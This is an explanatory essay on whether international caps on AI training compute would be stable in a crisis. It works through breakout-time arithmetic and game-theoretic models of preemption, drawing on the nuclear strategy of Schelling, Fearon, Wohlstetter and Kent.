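# Crisis instability and incentives to strike first when AI breakout times are short

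## Compute caps, breakout time and crisis stability

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that states may use to train AI systems. Its advocates want to hold back artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, and especially superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Some fear that humans would lose control of such a system, and others fear that the first country to build one would dominate the rest. But the chips that run permitted AI can also train prohibited AI, so a government that abandons the cap may be only weeks or months away from building the system that the cap was meant to prevent.

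Short breakout times may not matter much in quiet years, but in a political crisis, when each government is guessing at the other's next step, they could give both a reason to move first. Nuclear strategists worked on this problem through the Cold War. They used the term "crisis stability" for a condition in which neither side gains by acting first, even when both expect conflict.

No state has ever been subject to a compute cap, so none has been tested in a crisis. The available evidence comes from analogous cases (mostly nuclear), mathematical models, and exercises in which people play out a crisis.

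### What a cap limits, and why computing power

Compute is the processing power needed to train or run an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, while the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, however long the run lasts. Compute caps limit this total, which is a key determinant of what a large model can do, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

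It would make more sense to limit AI systems' abilities directly, as people who draft caps tend to admit. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and afterwards a dangerous system may already exist. By contrast, an inspector can calculate in advance how many FLOP a training run will use. Inspection is also easier because AI chips are specialised and expensive, few factories make them, and a leading model needs thousands of them in one place or on one network. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think countries can probably see a good deal of each other's AI projects for this reason, but warn that this could change if training needs fewer chips.

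In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty showing what a cap might look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon, so the limits they propose are strict. They measure hardware in units of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that performs 989 trillion (just under 10¹⁵) operations per second.

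| What the draft limits | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned above this size |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | 10²³ FLOP | Banned above this size |
| Medium-sized training runs | 10²² FLOP | Above this size, US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| Groups of chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Larger groups must sit in declared, monitored facilities |

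Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the lower threshold but would struggle to reach the upper one. The ban, at 10²⁴ FLOP, is also below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses and deliberately set the limit low as a buffer.

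The draft leaves the chips in existence because people would go on using them to run existing models. It acknowledges the risk. If governments scrapped the chips and the supply chain behind them, it estimates, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the means to make superintelligence, but it might need very little time if the chips remained. The draft is "optimistic" that strong verification and political will could manage this risk, but offers no calculation to support that.

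### Breakout time, with numbers

Breakout means leaving or breaking the cap and developing a prohibited AI system as fast as possible. It need not be secret, or even illegal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a treaty with a fixed term and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, which a government would be most likely to claim during a severe crisis.

Breakout time runs from the decision to break out to possession of the prohibited system. The easiest part to calculate is the training run:

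training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical speed that the chips really deliver, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Take 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation. Together they deliver 4×10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Suppose the prohibited system needs 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the draft treaty's ban. The run then lasts 1.25×10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. With a million chips it lasts about 15 days. (The same 100,000 chips would cross the 10²⁴ line itself in roughly seven hours.)

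The 5×10²⁶ figure is only an illustration, and the time required scales with it. If the system needed ten times as much compute, 100,000 chips would take four years and a million chips would take 145 days.

Preparation adds to the breakout time. Engineers have to take the chips off other work, wire them into one system, assemble the data and test the code. Training runs also fail and have to be restarted. If all this adds 60 days, a breakout time of 145 days becomes 205 and one of 15 days becomes 75, so for a country with a very large stock of chips, these delays would last longer than the training run itself. But a government can do much of the preparation in advance, under cover of permitted projects, without having decided to break out. A state that hedges in this way brings its breakout time back towards the length of the training run.

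Better algorithms shorten the run itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation behind a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year, which is why their treaty would ban much AI research as well as large training runs. If the ban failed and the trend continued, the example would change like this:

| Algorithmic progress since the cap began | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
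|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | 15 days |
| One year | 48 days | 5 days |
| Two years | 16 days | Under 2 days |

Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size would shorten the 145-day run to 20 days with little warning.

AI that automates AI research could speed up both the preparation for a breakout and the search for better algorithms, perhaps while the breakout is already under way. The economist Li Gan includes this effect in a model of a US-China pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan assumes that, with the same computing power, research runs ten times as fast once AI surpasses human scientists as it did when AI could first automate machine-learning engineering. Progress between those two points takes 18 months at full speed, with the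 first half taking 15 months and the second half 3. These are scenario assumptions that nobody has measured. If progress does accelerate in roughly this way, a cap that freezes AI at a high level leaves much less time than one that freezes it early.

Hardware growth can also shorten breakout time during a pause, because a limit on training does not by itself stop anyone building data centres. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months while both countries comply, and the weaker one starts six months behind. If the weaker country secretly resumes training on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the stronger country's frozen position. After a year of perfect compliance it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74, even though the gap in ability between the two countries has not changed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a related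 effect for a single developer, which ends a pause with more computing power than it had at the start and passes the later milestones faster.

Other states care about their response margin, which is breakout time minus the time they need to detect the breakout, decide what to do and make a response take effect. Suppose detection takes 30 days, the decision 10 and the response 20. The margin is then 85 days for a 145-day breakout and minus 45 days for a 15-day breakout, so nobody can stop the shorter one after it starts. Preparation for the training run adds to the margin only if other states notice it. If they notice nothing until the run begins, preparation lengthens breakout time and detection time equally, and the margin stays the same.

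A fixed standard for inspectors can therefore become inadequate during a pause. Gan gives the example of a monitoring system that detects cheating within ten months. This is fast enough at the start of the pause, when a cheat needs 12 months to catch up. If a secret programme begins a year later, however, the system detects it only after the cheat has taken the lead.

### What it means to act first

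When the response margin is negative, a government is tempted to act before the breakout begins, through either preemption or a preventive attack. Preemption means acting first because the government believes the other side is about to act. For example, it might disable a rival's data centre tonight because intelligence suggests that the rival will start a prohibited run tomorrow. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though no move is expected soon. For example, a government might attack a rival that is complying but will soon have a million chips instead of 100,000, to keep the breakout time from falling from 145 days to 15.

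Short breakout times make it harder to tell preemption from preventive attack. A rival that could complete a breakout in two weeks always looks as if it might be about to start one, so leaders who want a preventive attack can call it preemption, and may well believe that it is.

Crisis stability also differs from the stability of a long arms competition, which depends on whether either side gains by building more over several years. Crisis stability depends on whether either side gains by acting immediately. A cap can be stable in the long run but not in a crisis. Two governments might both prefer the cap to a race and find cheating unattractive in a normal year, yet each rush to break out once a confrontation convinces them that the cap is finished. Gan's model mostly addresses long-run stability, since its governments can pause, advance secretly or restart, but cannot launch military strikes.

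How much pressure a crisis creates depends on the first-mover advantage, which is what a side gains by acting before its rival. People disagree about how large this advantage is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report fears that advanced AI could cancel out an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do this. Gan's numbers give another reason to doubt that the advantage is large. In that scenario, a weaker country that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the frozen leader, but then slows down because it can no longer learn from the leader's work. The leader restarts on schedule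 and still reaches the final milestone first. Breaking out is worthwhile only if the temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the cheating country can exploit it before the other side recovers.

Rendall and colleagues argue that unjustified fears can still make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". They have no case to test this on, but it seems right, because leaders act on their beliefs about who has the advantage. Those beliefs are hard to correct with AI because, unlike planes or missiles, it is difficult to count, and two governments can look at the same programme and disagree about who is ahead.

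A crisis under a cap with short breakout times holds three dangers:

- A government resumes training first. It may prefer the cap to a race and still decide that being second out of the cap would be worse than being first.
- A government attacks first, by sabotage or by force, while the rival's data centres are still within reach. Some strategists want to turn this threat into a deterrent, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).
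- A government reads unclear evidence as cheating. A false alarm is a signal of violation from a state that is complying, and with a margin of days there may be no time to find out which kind of signal it is.

One of these dangers can also lead to another. A false alarm can prompt one side to resume training, which gives the other side real evidence of a violation, and it may respond with an attack.

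### Where things stand in December 2026

No international compute cap exists. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but the talks have led to little concrete action so far. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, traces the new round to a summit in Beijing in May. In September the two governments announced what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", along with a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and that the Chinese text simply says AI.

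Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue was under way by 11 November (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of this restricts training runs, and the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

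The companies have proposed going further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The same day Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Amodei also said that Anthropic was delaying its next large training run by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

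Companies would set these limits on capability or speed for themselves, unlike a compute cap agreed between states. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them, and that this is also true of countries, since American guardrails would be symbolic at best if China and Europe followed other rules or none. Fauchet wants a global agreement but doesn't specify what it would limit, who would monitor it or how to enforce it.

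## Why mutual fear can make both sides act first

Two governments that both prefer peace can still fight because each fears that the same fear will lead the other to strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players who fully understood this danger could still fall into it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar wants to leave, and the householder wants to let him. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and each added layer of suspicion is another reason to shoot first.

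Schelling points out that distrustful business partners have the same problem. Each is a little tempted to run off with the joint assets and suspects the other of considering it. Under a compute cap, acting first might mean attacking a rival's data centres, which is like shooting first in an armed standoff, or resuming prohibited training, which is closer to running off with the joint assets.

### The choice to wait or move

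Suppose two governments must each choose to wait (keep to the cap) or move (resume training or attack) without knowing what the other has chosen. The table shows how much one government values each outcome. The numbers are illustrative, and the other's payoffs have the same pattern.

| | Rival waits | Rival moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Government waits** | a = 10 | d = 0 |
| **Government moves** | b = 6 | c = 2 |

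Because a is greater than b, the government would rather keep the cap than get ahead by breaking it. Because c is greater than d, it would rather move than wait if the rival is going to move. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. If both governments wait, neither has a reason to switch, but the same is true if both move.

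The decision depends on p, the government's estimate of the chance that its rival will move. On average, waiting is worth (1 − p)a + pd and moving is worth (1 − p)b + pc. Waiting is better when

(1 − p)(a − b) > p(c − d)

which rearranges to

p < (a − b) ÷ [(a − b) + (c − d)]

Here a − b is what the government loses by moving when the rival would have waited, and c − d is what it loses by waiting when the rival moves. With the numbers in the table, these losses are 4 and 2, so the threshold is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The government waits unless it thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely to move. Schelling's equivalent rule is to hold back as long as the odds of an attack are lower than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting.

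If breakout is so quick that a government that waits too long cannot recover, d falls from 0 to −18. The government then loses 20 instead of 2 if it waits and the other side moves, so the threshold drops to 4 ÷ 24, or about 0.17. A one-in-six chance that the other side will move is now enough to make the government move, even though it values the cap as much as before and gains nothing extra by moving alone.

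A bigger reward for moving alone also lowers the threshold. If b were 9 instead of 6, the two thresholds would be 0.33 and 0.05. If b were more than 10, the government would move whatever it expected its rival to do. Reassurance would not stop it, because it would be acting out of ambition.

A government also has more reason to strike first if it expects a long crisis, because small chances of attack add up. In one version of the game, Schelling has the players take turns, with a small chance on every turn that one of them attacks for no good reason. If a government sees a 1% chance each day that its rival will attack, the cumulative chance passes 0.17 after 19 days but takes 110 days to pass 0.67. A government with a threshold of 0.17 that expects the crisis to last three weeks therefore has no reason to wait. In Schelling's version, the player with the first turn attacks immediately.

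### How breakout time changes the cost of waiting

Waiting does a government little harm if it has a large response margin. Suppose it needs one month to detect a breakout, two to decide what to do and one to act, for a total of four months. If the breakout takes 12 months, the margin is eight months. The government can wait for its rival to begin a breakout, then respond, and end up not much worse off than if it had acted at the start, so d stays close to c.

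With a two-month breakout, the margin is minus two months, so the rival has the prohibited system for two months before any response takes effect. How far d falls depends on what the rival can do in that time. It may not fall far if a brief lead is worth little, as in Gan's scenario, where the cheater overtakes the leader but still loses the race.

To take effect before the two-month breakout ends, the response must begin one month in, because it takes a month to carry out. The decision takes two months, so the debate must begin a month before the breakout does. Proof arrives only on the day the order must go out, so the government has to debate for two months without proof, and during the first month no violation has occurred yet. Leaders could eliminate the decision time by agreeing on a response in advance, but that would only raise the margin to zero, and it would remove the debate in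 which somebody might notice a monitoring error.

Short breakout times lower the threshold and also make it harder to tell whether the danger has reached it. A government with eight months to spare can wait and see what the rival does instead of estimating p, but one with a negative margin has to act on its estimate.

### When fear feeds on itself

In Schelling's simplest model, a small risk of attack doesn't grow as each side worries about the other's worries, though he expected it to. Each player has some known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. By the formula above, the threshold is 0.5.

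If each player has a 20% chance of attacking wrongly, both still choose to wait. The risk lowers the value of peace from 1 to 0.64, but fear doesn't add to that risk. If one player's chance rises just above 50%, the other attacks in self-defence, the first player anticipates this, and both attack. The danger therefore either stays at its original level or jumps to certainty. When the basic risk is too small to make anyone attack, reasoning about what the other player thinks doesn't increase the danger, because both players can see that the risk is too small.

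Schelling had to add an assumption to get a gradual spiral. One possibility is nervousness, as when a burglar's shaking hand frightens the householder, whose hand then shakes too. Another is a government of many people with different thresholds for attacking, where the decision depends partly on who is in the room. A warning system can have the same effect even if a single rational person is in charge. Operators can demand less evidence before they report an attack, which means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. If one side does this because it feels threatened, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side a good reason to demand less evidence too. Depending on how strongly each side reacts, the process may level off or keep escalating.

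Later theorists disagreed about whether calm, rational governments could get into such a spiral. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, found conditions under which a crisis is completely stable even though striking first has advantages. But Schelling's simplest model leaves out governments' uncertainty about how frightened or aggressive their rivals are, which is a common source of trouble.

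Suppose a government doesn't know which kind of rival it faces. Of all the kinds it might face, 10% would move whatever happened. The other 90% would rather wait, but have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. The rival is equally unsure about the government. The expected share of movers then grows as follows:

| Step in the reasoning | Who moves | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Those who would move anyway | 10% |
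| 1 | Also those with thresholds below 0.10 | 25% |
| 2 | Also those with thresholds below 0.25 | 47.5% |
| 3 | Also those with thresholds below 0.475 | 81% |
| 4 | Everyone, since no threshold is above 0.6 | 100% |

These are steps in an argument, so a clever adviser could work through all of them in an afternoon. No government's preferences change along the way, and nine out of ten kinds of government would have kept the cap if they had been sure that their rival would too. Having fewer aggressive governments doesn't help much. If only 1% would move regardless, and the rest had thresholds spread over the same range, it would still reach 100%, in eight steps instead of four.

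With thresholds spread from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of movers stays at 10%, because a 10% risk is too low to worry anyone who would rather wait. The share would climb to 100% here too if a large shock convinced both sides that the chance of the other moving was above 70%. From any lower starting point, it would fall back to 10%. Since shorter breakout times reduce everyone's threshold, they could push governments from this safer situation into the one in the table.

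Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not its rival's, and a few have costs so low that they would build in any case. Let L be the loss to a government that stays unarmed while its rival arms. If, for every cost c, the share of governments with costs below c is at least c ÷ L, then both governments are certain to arm in the only equilibrium (a set of choices that no player would want to change alone). In terms of thresholds, the condition is roughly that, for any probability of attack, at least that share of governments would find it high enough to act on.

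This result holds even if very few governments would build regardless of what the other side does, as long as some would. It fails if few governments are close to building anyway, because fear would then tip few of them into building. It also fails if everyone knows one side's preferences, because the spiral requires each side to be unsure about the other. The theorem assumes ideal reasoners, and real cabinets may not follow the argument to its end. It still shows that an arms race can be certain without stupidity, panic or many aggressive states.

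### What talking can do

Talk may not help here, because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, and so each has reason to claim peaceful intentions. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, concludes that talk has no effect in a model of crisis bargaining. A weak state would make whatever announcement got a strong state the best deal, so its rival would learn nothing from the announcement and the risk of war would stay the same.

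Baliga and Sjöström found an exception. They let each government send a message, Hawk or Dove, before it decides whether to arm. Very tough governments, which intend to arm, say Dove because they want an unarmed victim. Normal ones, which find arming costly, say Dove because they want peace. In between are fairly tough governments that will arm if their rival does but don't want to be alone in either choice. They say Hawk, because it lets them find out what the other side will do:

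| Messages | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Both say Hawk | Neither arms |
| One says Hawk, the other Dove | Both arm |
| Both say Dove | Normal governments stay unarmed and very tough ones arm |

After both sides send Dove messages, each knows that its rival is not one of the fairly tough governments. Fear would have spread through those governments, so normal ones can now risk waiting. If very tough governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero.

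The drawback is that a normal government sometimes trusts a very tough one and finds itself unarmed against an armed rival. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler. In 1935 Germany signed a naval accord limiting its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to respect it. Talk can also fail in the model. In some equilibria an arms race still happens about half the time, and in others both sides ignore the messages.

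Talks can't stabilize a compute cap if the first-mover advantage is so large that a government would break out even if it were sure its rival would wait. They also can't correct errors in the warning system, such as inspectors' mistakes. A dialogue like the one the United States and China opened in 2026 might therefore calm fears about intentions, but it would do little about either problem.

### How a first-strike advantage shrinks the room for a bargain

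Fearon doubts that two states would go to war only because each feared the other's fear, since they could resolve this by talking. In his 1995 article, he puts more weight on agreements that both sides like but neither can be trusted to keep. For example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so b is greater than a in the terms used above. Repeated dealings often help people cooperate, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person once may be killed.

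States usually have something to divide, and the division can make peace more attractive. Suppose states A and B are arguing over something worth 1 in total, and A's share under a peaceful deal is x. A wins a war with probability p₁ if it strikes first and p₂ if it strikes second. The war costs them C_A and C_B. A keeps the deal only if x is more than p₁ − C_A, and B keeps it only if x is less than p₂ + C_B. The room for a bargain is the gap between these limits:

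C_A + C_B − (p₁ − p₂)

The costs of war make this gap wider, and the advantage of striking first makes it narrower. Here is an example in which war costs each side 0.15:

| A's chance of winning if it strikes first | If it strikes second | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| 60% | 40% | 45% to 55% |
| 70% | 30% | None |

In the last row, each state will attack unless it gets more than 55% of the stakes, so no division can keep both from attacking. Both would still prefer many possible divisions to war, but no court or police force can make them stick to one.

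The less war would cost each side, the smaller the first-strike advantage needed to rule out a peaceful settlement. If war cost each side only 5% of the value of what is in dispute, a first-strike advantage of 55% to 45% would leave no settlement that both sides prefer to striking first. Governments that broke a compute cap by resuming training would not face the costs of a war, at least at first. If the same reasoning applies to them, a fairly modest first-mover advantage could leave no version of the cap that both would keep.

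Fearon notes that a technology may make both total victory and total defeat more likely without improving the attacker's odds. States that care most about survival might then find war less attractive, which would leave more room for a bargain. AI could plausibly have this effect and also increase the incentive to strike first, and there is currently no way to tell which effect would be stronger.

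Powell (2006) traces several cases in which states cannot commit to a peaceful deal, including those caused by first-strike advantages, to large and rapid shifts in the distribution of power. A short AI breakout could produce such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of preemptive war before one state develops it, mainly because states could not commit to a deal.

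Fearon, however, concludes that first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse, by leaving less room for a settlement when states are already bluffing or misjudging each other. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, none of them seems to have reasoned that someone was bound to attack regardless of any deal they reached. They had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. Worries about striking first came up late in the crisis, and leaders had to weigh them against the political drawbacks of looking like the aggressor.

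This also seems the better guide to a compute cap. But breakout times can shrink while a cap is in force, whereas the weapons of 1914 had not suddenly changed. Several peaceful years with a 12-month breakout time would therefore be weak evidence that peace would last if the breakout time fell to two months.

### Why preemptive wars are so rare

In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for preemptive attacks in history and found very few, which suggests that mutual fear is not a common cause of war. An essay published by the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, lists the three he counted in a century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six Day War of 1967. The first of these is open to argument, given Fearon's doubts about 1914.

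Other counts are much higher because they also include preventive wars. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 and estimated that 29% were preemptive, preventive or both. Lindley counted wars in which a state that was satisfied with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. The data don't record how soon the attackers expected trouble, so Lindley could not separate the two kinds. The higher figure is therefore compatible with Reiter's, since most of these wars may have been preventive.

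Reiter's finding should lower a sensible government's estimate of p, the chance that its rival will move. If it put p at 2% and the other payoffs stayed as they were in the first table, d would have to fall to −194 before moving made sense. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, a later book by Reiter similarly suggests that leaders tend to be careful and to recognise and avoid risky tactics, and that crises escalate less often than people fear.

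One reply is that the theory never predicted many preemptive wars. As Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains, such a war occurs only if the advantage of striking first exceeds the costs of fighting, which it rarely does. Smaller advantages still narrow the range of bargains both sides would accept, and the resulting wars would be recorded under other causes. This is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because mutual fear could then have contributed to almost any war without leaving clear evidence.

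Another reply is that past governments seldom faced anything like a two-month breakout with a permanent winner. The nuclear powers had the most to fear from a sudden attack, and they spent heavily on forces that could survive one. If they stayed calm because they could safely wait, their record is weak evidence of how governments that can't would behave. This is a reasonable point, but it also leaves the pessimists with hardly any historical cases to support their own view.

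The main objection to applying Reiter's evidence to a compute cap is that he counted wars. Leaders hesitate to start a war because it kills people, turns other countries against the attacker and may end in defeat. Restarting a training run does none of this directly, and a government can describe it as a precaution. It is more like building weapons, where the historical record is less reassuring. Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the rivalry between India and Pakistan as arms races that mutual distrust seems to have driven. Reiter's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that fear alone would make a government bomb its rival's data centres, but a much weaker reason to expect that government to leave its own chips idle.

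## First-strike stability between nuclear arsenals

The nuclear powers could wait in a crisis because they had weapons that would survive an attack. In the 1950s few people saw why this mattered. The common view was that no sane government would start a war once both sides had hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, called the balance between the two sides precarious.

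Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In the paper, he disputed the journalist Richard Rovere's claim that the Soviet Union would be mad to attack even if it had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the United States had only ten obsolete bombers with a hydrogen bomb each. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that a bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving such an attack, even if the ten were kept at separate bases in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater.

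The victim's ability to strike back after an attack, which Wohlstetter called a "strike-second" capability, is what deters an attacker. A retaliatory force must do six things: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy the target. Submarines, for example, are good at surviving but hard to get orders to. Buying more of a vulnerable weapon was a losing strategy. A squadron of heavy bombers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and one $16 million missile might destroy it. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better.

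Wohlstetter compared two countries that could each destroy the other's forces by striking first to gunmen in a Western. Some weapons could also provoke an attack because of their location. The United States was about to place Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, within easy reach of Soviet forces. The missiles had little chance of surviving to retaliate but would be very useful in a surprise attack, so Soviet planners might conclude that they were meant for one.

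### Missiles with many warheads

In the 1970s both superpowers deployed missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. Many of these missiles sat in silos, hardened underground launch tubes whose locations the other side knew. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo, one ten-warhead missile can destroy five silos. If each of those silos holds a ten-warhead missile, the attacker uses 10 warheads to destroy 50.

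Here is what happens if two countries have 100 missiles each, all in silos, and one attacks:

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 20 |
| Silos destroyed | 50 | 100 |
| Attacker's remaining warheads | 0 | 800 |
| Victim's remaining warheads | 50 | 0 |

An attacker with single-warhead missiles uses up its own force and still leaves the victim with half of its missiles. But if each missile carries ten warheads, whichever side fires first wins outright. Both governments can work this out, so each has a reason to fire first even if neither wants a war.

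Two warheads would not always destroy a silo. If each has a 70% chance of doing so, and they succeed or fail independently, 9% of the silos survive. The victim still has about nine missiles with 90 warheads, which could destroy dozens of cities.

Real arsenals also had weapons outside silos. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later worked at RAND, gives figures for mid-1983 in a memoir RAND published in 2008. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each, and the United States had 1,045 land-based missiles. At two warheads per silo, 209 SS-18s could have attacked every American silo. But the American missiles averaged only about two warheads each, so the Soviets would have used 2,090 warheads to destroy about 2,100. The United States would still have had another 8,100 on submarines and bombers, minus any destroyed in port or on the ground.

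The Soviet SS-18s were a better target because, in principle, 616 American warheads could have destroyed the 3,080 they carried. About two-thirds of all Soviet warheads were on land-based missiles, compared with a fifth of American ones. The Soviet Union therefore had both the more frightening missiles and more to lose by waiting.

### Kent and Thaler's index

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. Analysts usually tested deterrence by asking whether an attack would leave the Soviet Union worse off than peace would. Kent thought this test was too easy to pass, because leaders in a deep crisis might not expect peace to last. They would ask instead whether striking first would leave them better off than waiting and perhaps being struck.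 The concept covers only each side's forces. Kent knew that panic, bad information and misread intentions could also cause a war, but he did not think anyone could quantify them.

RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), by Kent and David Thaler, presented the method that turned this idea into an index:

index = (A's cost of going first ÷ A's cost of going second) × (B's cost of going first ÷ B's cost of going second)

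The index is 1 if neither side gains anything by going first and 0 if either could escape all cost by doing so. Each side's cost has two parts:

cost = damage to itself + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the other side)

Damage here is the share of a country's people, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys. The second part reflects the assumption that leaders dislike leaving an enemy intact but care much less about that than about their own losses.

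Suppose that whichever side strikes first suffers 50% damage and the other suffers 65%. Each side's loss is its own damage plus 0.3 times the undamaged share of the other side. The loss is about 0.60 for striking first (0.50 + 0.3 × 0.35) and 0.80 for striking second (0.65 + 0.3 × 0.50). Each side's ratio is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, and the index is the product of both sides' ratios, 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

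Each ratio is also the probability of attack above which striking first has a lower expected cost than waiting, a version of the threshold in Schelling's game. Kent took the expected cost of waiting to be the cost of going second multiplied by the chance that the other side attacks. At 60/80, striking first has the lower expected cost only if that chance is above 75%. At 20/80, the threshold falls to 25% and the index to 0.06.

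According to the RAND memoir, Kent normally used the index to compare alternative forces, without claiming it measured how safe any of them was. This was wise, because the index leaves out a good deal. Costs of 6 and 8 give the same result as costs of 60 and 80, though leaders might risk the smaller war more readily. Two ratios of 0.5 also score the same as ratios of 0.25 and 1, even though in the second case one side is strongly tempted to strike first and the other has no reason to.

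By this measure, American and Soviet forces in the late 1980s were fairly stable, because each side had enough weapons that would survive a first strike. Putting forces on alert looks threatening but can make a first strike less attractive, since submarines at sea and bombers ready for take-off are harder to destroy. Kent and colleagues found that cutting the number of weapons alone did little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and where they were based mattered more. Some kinds of cheating on arms agreements could even improve stability, because an attacker can't target hidden missiles.

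Partial missile defences produced low first-strike stability in Kent's analysis. In one of his hypothetical cases, the United States has 5,000 missile warheads and Soviet defences can stop 3,800. If the Soviet Union waits and the United States fires them all, 1,200 get through. If the Soviet Union strikes first and destroys 1,200 warheads, it can stop all the rest, so it can escape the American missiles only by striking first. Kent showed a chart of such results to a senior official in President Reagan's missile defence programme. The official said, "This is where we want to be," and pointed to the area of lowest stability.

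Kent felt that first-strike stability never got the attention it deserved in arms control, but the idea did enter diplomacy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union aimed to remove "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by prioritizing forces that could survive one.

### Launch on warning

A country with vulnerable silos can also avoid losing its missiles by firing them before the enemy's warheads arrive, which is called launch on warning. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified documents, describes it as a feature of American strategy since the late 1970s.

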